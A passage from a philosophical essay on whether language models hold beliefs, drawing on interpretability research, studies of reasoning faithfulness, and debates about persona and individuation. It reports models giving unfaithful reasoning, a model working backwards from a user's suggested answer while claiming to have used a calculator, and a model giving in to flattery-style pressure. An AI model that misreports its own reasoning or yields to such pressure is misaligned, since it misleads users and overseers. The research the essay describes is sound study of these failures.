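- **The reader.** This is the most promising candidate, but it risks giving meaning to too much. If frogs evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and was a reliable sign of rain, readers could learn from it, yet the frogs would not be speaking English.

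The remaining explanation is that the model itself intended the name to refer to Robespierre. An interpretationist can easily accept this if attributing beliefs and intentions to the model generally explains its behaviour well.

Stone and Stojnić think that no intention is needed for the text to be about Robespierre. Suppose a friend plays the same game with the revolutionary Paul Barras in mind, but misremembers history and writes what GPT-4 wrote. They hold that the text is still about Robespierre, because the facts in it fit him. This is a good reply for this example, where the description largely settles whom the text is about. It is less clear that the reply is enough for a name that a model keeps using. If a user later asks where Starlight was born and the model answers "Arras", which is Robespierre's birthplace and appears nowhere in the description, then the model is using the new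 name to retrieve what it has stored about him. Someone with beliefs about Robespierre would use the name in the same way, but a model that merely recognised him from the description could also answer "Arras".

### What people born blind know

Studies of people blind from birth can partly test what language can supply in place of a sense. In "Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults" (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though imperfectly, on everything except colour.

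The pattern of disagreements suggested that blind people infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, rather than remembering what sighted people tell them. If they were remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people found the easiest of these features to put into words, but they did not. In 2021, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found a similar division within knowledge of colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But like sighted participants, they judged that two bananas are more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations.

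Someone born blind who has learned that swans are white clearly believes it, so a person can have beliefs about visible properties without ever having seen anything. The study shows that knowledge built from testimony and inference can be extensive and still have unexpected gaps. It cannot show that belief requires no senses at all, because its blind participants could touch, hear and smell, and had lived among animals and people all their lives.

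### Roses rated by a model

Researchers have looked for similar gaps in language models. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues compared models with people on 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and about 3,500 raters. Some ratings measured qualities such as how pleasant or arousing a word is. Others measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or by using a part of the body such as the hands or feet. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rated the words on the same scales. Their ratings were most like people's on the non-sensory scales, less so on the sensory ones, and least so on those about movement. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on visual features. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the preprint of this work, concluded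 that language alone yields "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge".

Those models are old, but *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The two models it tested matched human ratings fairly well on most dimensions, but their sensory ratings stayed far below the human ceiling. It also searched the models' activations for internal features that rise and fall with the human ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with those ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The search found such features for the sensory dimensions too, so a model may carry more sensory information than its answers show. These correlations need some caution, because the best match among many features will look good partly by luck.

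A chat model's training data may also have included published ratings or pictures. For this reason, *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) tests word embeddings, which are much simpler. Each embedding is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words tend to appear near a word in text. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which embeddings correlated with human perceptual experience. Ordinary text evidently contains some information about how things look and feel, and even a system much simpler than a language model can capture it.

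None of this counts much against a model having beliefs about capitals. A model that misjudges how much people experience roses through smell may have a limited understanding of "fragrant", as Chalmers would predict. But whether a city is a capital doesn't depend on how it smells or looks, and a person with a poor sense of smell can still be quite sure where the Spanish parliament meets.

### Pixels and tools

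Many current models also accept images. The contents of a photograph of Madrid come from the city itself rather than from a writer's description, so images provide another kind of causal contact. Shanahan doubted in 2022 that this was enough. A model that says "This is a picture of a dog" may be responding to a kennel, because kennels often appear beside dogs in its data. He thought talk of belief would be less problematic if a system formed a hypothesis about an image, checked it and learned from its mistakes. However, the kennel example shows that a system can be wrong about what it sees, as people can, and the remedy is to test it on pictures that show only a dog or only a kennel.

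A phone camera records millions of pixels and presumably feels nothing, so pixels alone do not amount to experience. Inside a model, an image becomes lists of numbers, as text does, and Chalmers finds it puzzling that such a small difference in processing should separate a system that senses from one that doesn't. Perhaps neither kind of model has sensory states, or perhaps only a model with images has them, because images play a different role in it. Chalmers tentatively prefers a third answer, that a text-only model also has them when it reads a sufficiently detailed description of an image file. Whether any of these states is felt is a further question about consciousness. Images also made little difference to what early systems could do with words. Chalmers notes that GPT-4 performed about equally well on standardised tests with and without them.

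Tool use is more relevant to Shanahan's demand. A system that looks up a train to Madrid, tries to book it and receives an error message gets information that was not in its training data, and can change its plan. Shanahan agreed that a system which regularly consulted outside sources would have a better claim to beliefs, though he assigned them to the whole system rather than the model and stressed that it was still far from a human inquirer. He was also cautious about robots. In SayCan, a robot from 2022, the language model proposed steps such as finding a sponge, a word it had learned only from text, while a separate module used the sensors to judge which steps were feasible.

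But the capacity he asked for, to revise a belief when the evidence goes against it, is not essentially tied to eyes or hands. A robot that kept calling Barcelona the capital of Spain with an atlas open in front of its camera would lack this capacity. A text-only system would have at least some of it if it corrected itself when a user quoted the atlas, but stood by "Madrid" when a user merely complained.

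## Thinking, reasoning text and consciousness

Thinking is an episode, such as judging, inferring or working something out. It takes some time and then ends, whereas a belief can last for decades. A system that reads the quoted atlas, compares it with its own answer and works out which is right would be doing something, but a system need not be doing anything to believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Smithies, in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, points out that your beliefs persist while you are thinking about something else, or about nothing at all.

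Belief and thinking can each occur without the other. A man in dreamless sleep believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain but isn't thinking about it. A novelist who works out how Spanish politics would have gone if Barcelona had been the capital is thinking hard, but she doesn't believe the premise or most of what she derives from it.

In a language model, this difference roughly matches the one between the weights and a running computation. When nobody is using the model, its weights are a file on a disk. If the file holds beliefs, they are like the sleeper's. A model that works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 may calculate 21 as an intermediate step before reaching 49 and keep neither number after the conversation, so it could think without gaining a lasting belief. To find out whether a model thinks, we have to look at what happens between the question and the answer, where many models write text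 that companies often label "thinking".

### Working on paper

The label could be wrong in more than one way. A woman doing long multiplication on paper needs the written figures to do the calculation, so she isn't describing one that happens elsewhere. A witness who explains how she recognised a face is reporting something that has already happened, and may be mistaken about it. A pupil who copies his neighbour's answer and then invents working to go above it is neither calculating nor reporting how he got the answer.

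A model's reasoning text can serve the same purpose as the figures on paper. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps before it produces a token, and it needs the text for anything longer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest that writing tokens and reading them back may be one of the ways a model computes. This use of text also fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's stated probabilities varied with the reasoning that came before them.

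But text can help to produce an answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

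Both models date from early 2025, and later models may have different rates. The design also shows only that the text left something out. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out what a model was doing instead.

### Reasoning backwards from the answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. They built a stand-in for parts of the network out of millions of "features", many of which become active for a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then graphed how features raised or lowered each other's activity on the way to an answer. Because the stand-in is imperfect, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or boosting features in the real model. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they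 published are successes.

In one problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5. The user said he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't compute this cosine directly, but it wrote 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to find what the cosine would have to be. Suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's number, the written reasoning ended at the new number.

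When the user didn't suggest an answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, though the method could have missed one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did take the square root of 64. It got this problem right whatever answer the user suggested.

The model needed the written 0.8 for its next step, but the text about the cosine was a false report because it presented as a premise something the model had derived from the conclusion. Reasoning text can therefore be both part of a model's thinking and a false account of it. Calling the text "thinking" is reasonable where changing it would change the answer, but we can't infer that the reasons in it are the real ones.

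### Shoppers and sums

People also give false accounts of their reasons. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers said they chose an item for its fabric, but their choice depended on its position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the process behind a choice, so they give a reason that seems plausible. They noted that outsiders who guessed at the participants' reasons tended to give the same ones.

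Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when asked to add 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum while another worked out that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got this, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method textbooks teach. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training data, but learned to add in a different way.

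The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache also draw this comparison. Their invited commentary with colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cites experiments on choice blindness. In a well-known version, people choose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph, and many then explain why they chose it.

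We don't conclude that these people weren't thinking, so a false explanation of a sum is poor evidence that a model isn't. But the comparison doesn't excuse the model's two errors equally. The commentary also notes that people can genuinely introspect on slow, step-by-step reasoning, whereas the shoppers were explaining a quick preference. The addition case is like theirs. The cosine case is worse, because the model gave its false account in the middle of written working, where people's accounts of their reasoning are usually most reliable.

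### From Dallas to Austin

If a model can think without writing anything, there should be signs of it inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between the two cities, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

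The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The researchers then tested each step:

- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.
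- When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The last result is the strongest evidence of inference, because an inference with California as its middle step should end at Sacramento, while a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would give no reason to expect that answer. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both the link and the inference.

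Some philosophers would still hesitate to call this inferring. Paul Boghossian argues that a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws it for that reason. Nothing in the graph corresponds to taking Texas to support Austin. But it is also hard to find anything that does in a person who answers "Austin" after half a second, and a condition that excludes most quick human reasoning is too strict for ordinary thinking.

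### Words a model could say but doesn't

Gurnee and colleagues looked for such silent steps more systematically in July 2026, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger later applied to false facts in a prompt. Let **h** be the activations at one layer and **h**_final the activations at the end of the network, from which the model computes its next token. For each layer, the researchers calculated

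J = average of ∂**h**_final / ∂**h**,

which measures how a small change in **h** tends to affect the end of the network, both at the same point in the text and at every later point. They averaged this over a thousand passages. Multiplying the current activations by J and applying the model's own final step gives a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, these are words that the activations would generally dispose the model to say at some point, whether or not it is about to say them.

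The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activations that a small number of these words, usually no more than 25, can account for. It makes up less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity, yet a good deal of reasoning seems to pass through it. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", "spider" appears in the J-space as an intermediate step. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 questions like this, swapping the intermediate step changed the answer to match 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

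Swapping the middle step, "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the pattern for "spider" already contained some "8", and swapping it simply swapped the answers, both swaps should work at the same depth. In Opus 4.5, another model in the series, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list in that order for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

Much of what a model does, however, doesn't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and various tasks, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space.

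| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

After the swap, the model identifies the passage as French and reasons accordingly, but it goes on writing Spanish. For a dispositionalist, this is an in-between case of believing that the passage is in Spanish. A representationalist has to decide which of two states is the belief, and the one in the J-space is the better candidate because the model can use it for tasks as different as naming an author and naming a currency.

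The experiments also partly answer the earlier question of whether one state or many habits produce a model's consistent answers. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent together, which separate habits would not explain. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, similar swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. The swaps failed mostly where the original concept had been weak in the J-space, so the model may have been relying on something the lens doesn't detect.

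The lens also shows which concepts are active but not how they fit together. "Madrid", "capital" and "Spain" could all appear while a model was judging that Madrid is the capital of Spain, wondering whether it is, or supposing that it isn't. The results are good evidence that models combine concepts in steps they don't write out, but a list of words doesn't show which attitude, if any, a model has to a proposition.

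### What the study claims about consciousness

The paper comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and compares its results with a theory of human consciousness, so its exact claims matter. It distinguishes two senses of "conscious". Information is access-conscious if a system can report it, reason with it and use it to control its behavior. A state is phenomenally conscious if it is felt. Most of the brain activity that keeps you upright is conscious in neither sense.

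According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has several of the *functional* properties that the theory associates with conscious access. They don't claim that a model reproduces the whole architecture, because the brain's broadcast depends on loops of activity, which a model's network lacks within a single pass. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the results don't show whether Claude feels anything.

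Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, hold that information entering the workspace is the same thing as someone being conscious of it, so nothing in principle prevents a machine from being conscious. They consider the study a landmark but urge caution, because the model has no body or lasting memory of its own past, and its sense of self differs from a person's. Someone who thinks experience involves more than function can accept all the study's experimental results and still think Claude experiences nothing.

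### Belief as a feeling of conviction

If believing requires experience, we can't establish that language models have beliefs without first establishing that they are conscious. Smithies holds that to believe something is to feel convinced of it, or to be disposed to feel that way. In his example, he began election week in November 2020 doubtful that Biden would win, grew more confident as the votes came in, and finally felt the matter was settled. He thinks this last feeling differs from confidence and doubt as pain differs from hunger, and that it needn't involve any sensation or mental image.

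On this view, the case against belief in language models is short:

- A system believes something only if it is at least disposed to feel convinced of it.
- Only a system that can have conscious experiences can be disposed to feel anything.
- Language models can't have conscious experiences.
- Therefore language models have no beliefs.

Smithies argues mainly against functionalists, who identify a belief by its causal role. Smithies quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if the belief were true. A model that addresses a letter to Madrid when trying to reach the Spanish government seems to have at least one such disposition, whether or not it feels anything.

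Smithies replies with an imaginary madman, Karl, who feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse. Karl's conviction has none of the usual effects, such as making him anxious or leading him to call the police. A functionalist will probably say that Karl doesn't believe it. But Karl is plainly irrational, and he wouldn't be if he were merely imagining an impostor without evidence. Smithies concludes that Karl's conviction is a belief, because it is subject to the norms that apply to beliefs, such as that a belief should fit the evidence and guide action, and any state subject to those norms is a belief.

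This argument targets the claim that a belief must play a certain role. If it succeeds, a feeling of conviction is enough for belief. The argument that language models lack beliefs depends on a different claim, that belief requires such a feeling. Smithies accepts that claim too and has argued for it in earlier work, but Karl's case doesn't support it.

A functionalist could use Smithies's argument against him. Suppose a model keeps answering "Barcelona" after a user has quoted an atlas, and we criticise it for ignoring the evidence. If we would criticise a person in the same way, then the model's state is subject to the norms of belief, and by Smithies's principle it is a belief, whether or not it is felt. To avoid this conclusion, he would have to say that we are criticising the model only as we might criticise a faulty thermometer. He does allow that some representations aren't subject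 to these norms, such as whatever in your head represents the grammar of your language. But such representations also serve a single purpose and combine with little else you know, so a functionalist can explain why they aren't beliefs without mentioning feelings.

### The sleeper and the man in denial

Most beliefs are unfelt most of the time, which poses a difficulty for Smithies. He answers that a person who believes something need only be disposed to feel convinced of it. The man in dreamless sleep feels nothing about Madrid, but he would feel convinced that it is the capital of Spain if he woke up and considered the question.

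Unconscious beliefs are harder for Smithies's account to explain. A man might sincerely deny that his business is failing, yet avoid opening letters from the bank and quietly stop buying stock. Many people would say that deep down he believes it is failing. Smithies can say that the man is disposed to feel convinced of this but that self-deception masks the disposition, much as packing material can keep a fragile glass from breaking. But if he never stops deceiving himself, our only evidence for the belief is the unopened letters and the empty shelves, and we are identifying the belief by its functional role alone.

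Something in the sleeper's brain must explain why, once awake, he would feel convinced that Spain's capital is Madrid rather than Barcelona. That state lasts all night without any feeling. A functionalist will say that this stored state is the belief and that the feeling is one of its effects. Smithies can answer that it counts as a belief only because it could produce the feeling. The cases of sleep and denial show that his account needs an unfelt state with much the same role as the functionalist's, though they don't refute him.

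### Whether only experience can be about anything

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality, such as Terence Horgan and John Tienson, have a broader reason to require consciousness. They hold that conscious states are about things because of what it is like to have them, and that unconscious states can be about things only through their connection to conscious ones. If they are right, a system with no experience has neither beliefs nor thoughts, and the steps from Dallas to Austin are not about anything for the system itself.

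The main argument for this view is that experience must make content definite, because everything else leaves it unsettled, as evolution does with the toad's internal state. When you think about a fly, it seems quite definite to you that you are thinking about a fly and not just a small dark thing.

It isn't clear that experience can make a belief about Madrid. On Putnam's Twin Earth, somebody with the same experiences as you would be thinking about a different city with the same name. Smithies himself grants that people with identical experiences can think different thoughts if their surroundings differ. So at least part of what makes a thought about Madrid is a connection to Madrid, which a model may have through text. A defender can reply that experience supplies the rest, such as the difference between thinking of a city and of a collection of city-parts. This is an advantage over rival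 theories if they can't explain the difference in their own terms, but a failure to explain it so far doesn't prove that they never will.

### If belief does require consciousness

If one of these arguments is sound, language models have beliefs only if they are conscious, and nobody has shown whether they are. Smithies thinks that we understand conviction from our own case and can't analyse it in terms of what it does. If he is right, a model could pass all the usual tests of belief, both of behaviour and of inner function, and we still wouldn't know whether it had beliefs.

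Asking the model doesn't settle the question either. Its training data includes many human descriptions of feeling convinced, so it could produce one whether or not it feels anything. Anthropic reports that when researchers removed the contents of the J-space, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of someone else's experience in an imagined scene. The J-space evidently helps the model write about experience, whether its own or someone else's.

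Even a conscious model might not have the beliefs that its answers suggest. If Smithies is right that conviction is enough for belief, a model that felt convinced that Barcelona was the capital of Spain would believe it, even if it wrote "Madrid" every time. Chalmers's quasi-beliefs would then be more useful than beliefs for predicting what models will do, because his definition depends only on behaviour. A safety evaluator could define deception as getting a user to believe what the model quasi-disbelieves, and test for it without deciding whether the model feels anything.

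A feeling of conviction would also need someone to feel it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space already exists in the base model, before post-training, but seems to reflect no particular point of view there. After post-training, it contained the assistant's own reactions. When a user casually mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medicine, "WARNING" appeared while the model was still processing the user's message. In the base model, such words appeared only once it began writing the assistant's reply. If anything here has beliefs, it could be the network or the character that post-training taught it to play.

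## Which entity would hold the belief, and how stable it must be

The network and the character are only two of the candidates. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call choosing among them the individuation problem. The problem is to determine which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. Even someone who regards a model's beliefs as a useful fiction faces it, because they must still decide which entity to treat as having the beliefs.

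The choice of entity affects how much a model's inconsistency matters. If a model names Madrid as the capital of Spain to one user and Barcelona to another, either one believer has contradicted itself or two believers disagree, in which case each may be fully coherent.

### Weights, machines and threads

Chalmers asks what a user is talking to. He looks for an entity that actually processes the user's messages and produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, forms a single system, and has a coherent set of the quasi-beliefs it appears to have.

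As Beckmann and Butlin recount, he rules out the model itself because it is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behavior varies too much across contexts to fit one set of beliefs. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one machine handles many conversations at once and a company may send successive messages in one conversation to machines in New York, Texas and California. If each machine were a believer, the user would be talking to three believers in turn and sharing each with other users.

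An instance, the model running on one conversation, avoids these difficulties wherever the computation takes place. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same thing afterwards, so he prefers a thread to an instance. In his definition, which Congdon quotes, a thread is a series of instances, each of which succeeds the last by receiving its conversation as context. Succession works roughly like memory. Chalmers compares it to the television series *Severance*, in which one body has two separate streams of memory, one for the office and one for home.

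Congdon objects that somebody could alternate between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet after every token and would probably still get coherent text. He concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the scale of single tokens. The philosopher Jonathan Birch similarly argues that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one run of the network to the next. He thinks this is too little to make a lasting subject, so the persisting partner in conversation is an illusion.

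Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections are much richer than this. When the network processes a token, its attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text, store two lists of numbers. One list, the key, works like an index entry, and the other, the value, holds the information. At later tokens, each head looks for keys that match what it needs and retrieves their values. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it has

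8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000

such links, each carrying 128 numbers. The links can carry something like an intention. Claude was writing a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and features for "rabbit" became active before it had written the first word. Attention carried them forward until the line ended with "a starving rabbit".

Language models pass stored numbers as well as words from one step to the next, contrary to the claim that only words pass. But companies often delete these numbers and recompute them from the transcript, with almost identical results, so Birch can say that the transcript and the weights were enough. He would be right about where the information comes from, but it doesn't follow that the earlier states have no effect. What matters for belief is that a state formed early in a conversation can affect what the system does later.

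A different model can't use the old model's keys and values and has to build its own from the transcript. If it took over after "His hunger", it might aim for "habit" instead of "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that switching models replaces one mind with another, and they prefer the instance to the thread. The switch makes little difference for the fact about Madrid, since both models would have learned it in training. It matters more for whatever the first model was planning but had not yet written.

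Many products also keep notes between conversations. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's lasting identity has to be rebuilt from external records like these. An agent might recall its name, role and goals when asked about each, yet never have all of them active together when it acts. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that retrieving notes can make a system appear continuous even though no lasting state constrains what it writes. Andy Clark and David Chalmers, however, argue that written notes can hold beliefs. In their well-known example, Otto has a failing memory and writes everything down in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. They argue that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up. A model's memory file could play the same part in a believer that lasts beyond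 one conversation, if the model reliably consulted the file and acted on it.

### An actor with no life off stage

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023) that we think of a chat system as playing a character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it, but a model of that time could just give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerated its final answer, it might name a different object that also fit those answers, so it may never have settled on one. They suggest that the model similarly maintains many possible characters, which the conversation gradually narrows down.

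If the model is playing a character, it says "Madrid is the capital of Spain" because a well-informed assistant would say so. Shanahan (2025) observes that current systems can take on an endless variety of personas if suitably prompted. One might conclude that neither the model nor the character believes anything, since the character is only a part the model is acting.

But an actor who plays a geography teacher without a script needs to know some geography, so role play requires information somewhere. The assistant is also not quite like a character in a novel, because it can affect the real world, for example by writing the address on a letter. A human actor can believe one thing and say another because he has a life outside the theatre. If a system plays the assistant from the first message to the last, it is unclear what it would mean for the system to only pretend to hold a belief about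 Madrid.

Beckmann and Butlin also think there is more structure behind the characters than the role-play account implies. They cite work in which researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it became malicious on unrelated subjects too, as if the training had selected a whole character. In another study, Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and averaged each model's activations for each role. In one of them, Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The main dimension in all three models ran from roles similar to the trained assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon.

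Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had shifted from the assistant to a character that claimed to be conscious. They left the text alone and changed only the keys and values stored for the model's own earlier words, pushing them towards the assistant. The model answered "who are you?" with "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten before the change, and called itself a language model every time after it. They describe the result as preliminary, but it suggests that stored activations, as well as the text, help to maintain a character.

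Whether a character has beliefs of its own depends partly on how much the model's internal representations of truth change when it takes on that character. In one study that Beckmann and Butlin describe, these representations stayed largely intact in models that played historical figures convincingly, but changed more broadly in models that had turned malicious through training. Congdon objects that a single instruction to play a villain inverts all of a model's quasi-beliefs, and that anything so easily inverted is hardly a psychological state. The study partly answers this objection, because such an instruction may change what the model says without changing its underlying state.

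Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" only for the deeper and more stable kind of character, and they add two candidates to the list. One is a persona within a single conversation, so a change of persona means a new mind. The other is the set of mechanisms that produce a persona in every conversation where it appears. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose among these two and the instance.

### Ana, Tom and the capital of Spain

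Suppose Ana and Tom are using the same weights at the same time, in separate conversations that have no access to each other. Ana asks for the capital of Spain, and the model answers "Madrid" and plans her a visit to the parliament there. Tom says the capital is Barcelona and spends twenty messages telling the model that a real friend would trust him, until it agrees. When he then asks it to address a letter to the Spanish government, it gives the city as Barcelona.

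| Candidate | Who believes what |
|---|---|
| The weights | One believer, which says "Madrid" in most conversations and "Barcelona" after a certain kind of pressure |
| A machine | It depends on where the company sends the messages; a machine that handles both conversations believes both things |
| The instance | Two believers: Ana's believes it is Madrid, and Tom's has changed its mind |
| The thread | The same two, but Tom's would survive a switch of models halfway |
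| A persona in one conversation | The same two, unless the pressure brought out a new persona, which never believed it was Madrid |
| A persona across conversations | One believer, the assistant, which holds contradictory beliefs |
| Nobody (role play) | The model plays an informed assistant for Ana and a compliant friend for Tom |

Beckmann and Butlin defend the idea that a single persona can span conversations. One objection is that this would make one mind believe both *p* and not-*p*. They reply that such a mind would have branches, and that contradictions between branches are no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the difference. They compare such a mind to one in a television series, where a company runs several copies of an engineer's uploaded mind, all with the same skills and temperament.

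But the branches can't reason together. Ana's conversation contains the information that parliament sits in the capital, and Tom's contains the claim that the capital is Barcelona. A single believer who held both should be able to conclude that parliament sits in Barcelona, or else notice that something is wrong, but no part of the system can do either. A person who believed different things in March and April could at least remember the earlier view and compare it with the later one.

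The instance is the best candidate for most questions about belief, because its states can be combined in an inference. Treating the instance as the believer also fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that the degree of belief about the same patient differs between conversations containing different reasoning, as it might between two doctors. We can still say that a model "believes" Madrid is the capital, meaning that its instances generally do. But how stable a belief must be should depend on which entity we say holds it. An instance that lasts for ten minutes doesn't need to agree with every other instance, whereas a claim about the model as a whole requires agreement across conversations.

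### Holding on and letting go

A belief has to last long enough to be used in reasoning and action. Ana's instance combines "Madrid is the capital" with "parliament sits in the capital" to conclude that parliament sits in Madrid, and then chooses a train. It couldn't draw that conclusion if it lost the first state before reaching the second, and if the conclusion were gone before the booking, it couldn't guide the choice of train. A belief also has to change in response to evidence, which a delusion typically does not.

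So how often a system changes its answer matters less than what makes it change. What a user says can be evidence, and probability theory shows how much weight it deserves. If *r* is how many times likelier the user's objection would be if the answer were wrong than if it were right, then

odds that the answer is right, after the objection = odds before ÷ *r*.

Suppose *r* is 50. An instance that starts with a credence of 0.9999 in Madrid has odds of 9,999 to 1. The objection should reduce these to about 200 to 1, which is still a credence of 0.995. If the dispute is about an event after the model's training data ends, and the instance starts with a credence of 0.6, the same objection should reduce its credence to about 0.03, and it would be right to back down.

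Once Tom has said that it is Barcelona, however, he will probably say so again whether or not he is right. So *r* for his second message is close to 1, and twenty messages from him are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Some systems will maintain a claim in some respects but not in others. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who reads that the bridge on his way to work is closed for a month. Ben understands the message and would tell anyone who asked, yet he drives to the bridge the next two mornings. Schwitzgebel considers this an in-between case of belief, in which it isn't quite right to say either that Ben believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't. He compares it to a computer that hardly ever crashes except after printing. If asked whether the computer is stable, its owner should describe when it crashes instead of answering yes or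 no.

Other philosophers want a definite answer about what Ben believes. Some go by his considered judgment, which would mean that he believes the bridge is closed, while others go by what he does. Some say that he switches between two beliefs, and others that he holds both at once. Schwitzgebel argues that in-between cases are possible on every leading account of belief, including representationalism, because an inner state may play only part of the role of a belief.

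Tom's instance seems to have changed its belief, at least if it acts on "Barcelona" from then on. For the weights, Schwitzgebel's approach works better. The description "it says Madrid, except after long appeals to friendship" is more informative than either "it believes it" or "it doesn't", and it helps a user know what to watch for.

### Hinges and a web

Some beliefs should be harder to give up than others. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), W. V. Quine pictured a person's beliefs as a connected whole that touches experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with our beliefs, we can choose which to revise, and we usually change one near the edge because this disturbs the rest least. Any belief can in principle be revised, but giving up arithmetic would mean giving up almost everything else.

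In the notes published as *On Certainty* (1969), Ludwig Wittgenstein compared some propositions to the hinges on which a door turns, because doubt and inquiry require that some things be exempt from doubt. We don't normally hold "I have hands" on the basis of evidence, since any evidence would be less certain than the proposition itself. Which propositions are exempt can change over time. One of his examples, written around 1950, was that nobody had ever been on the Moon, which stopped being true in 1969.

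Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, asked whether language models protect any of their commitments in this way. They distinguish being certain of something from its being central, which depends on how much else would have to change if it were false. They chose five propositions, and for each they told the model the opposite:

- the Earth is flat
- the Apollo Moon landing was fake
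- Barcelona is the capital of Spain
- evolution is false
- 2 + 2 = 5.

They consider arithmetic foundational in the strict sense, and Madrid the most peripheral of the five.

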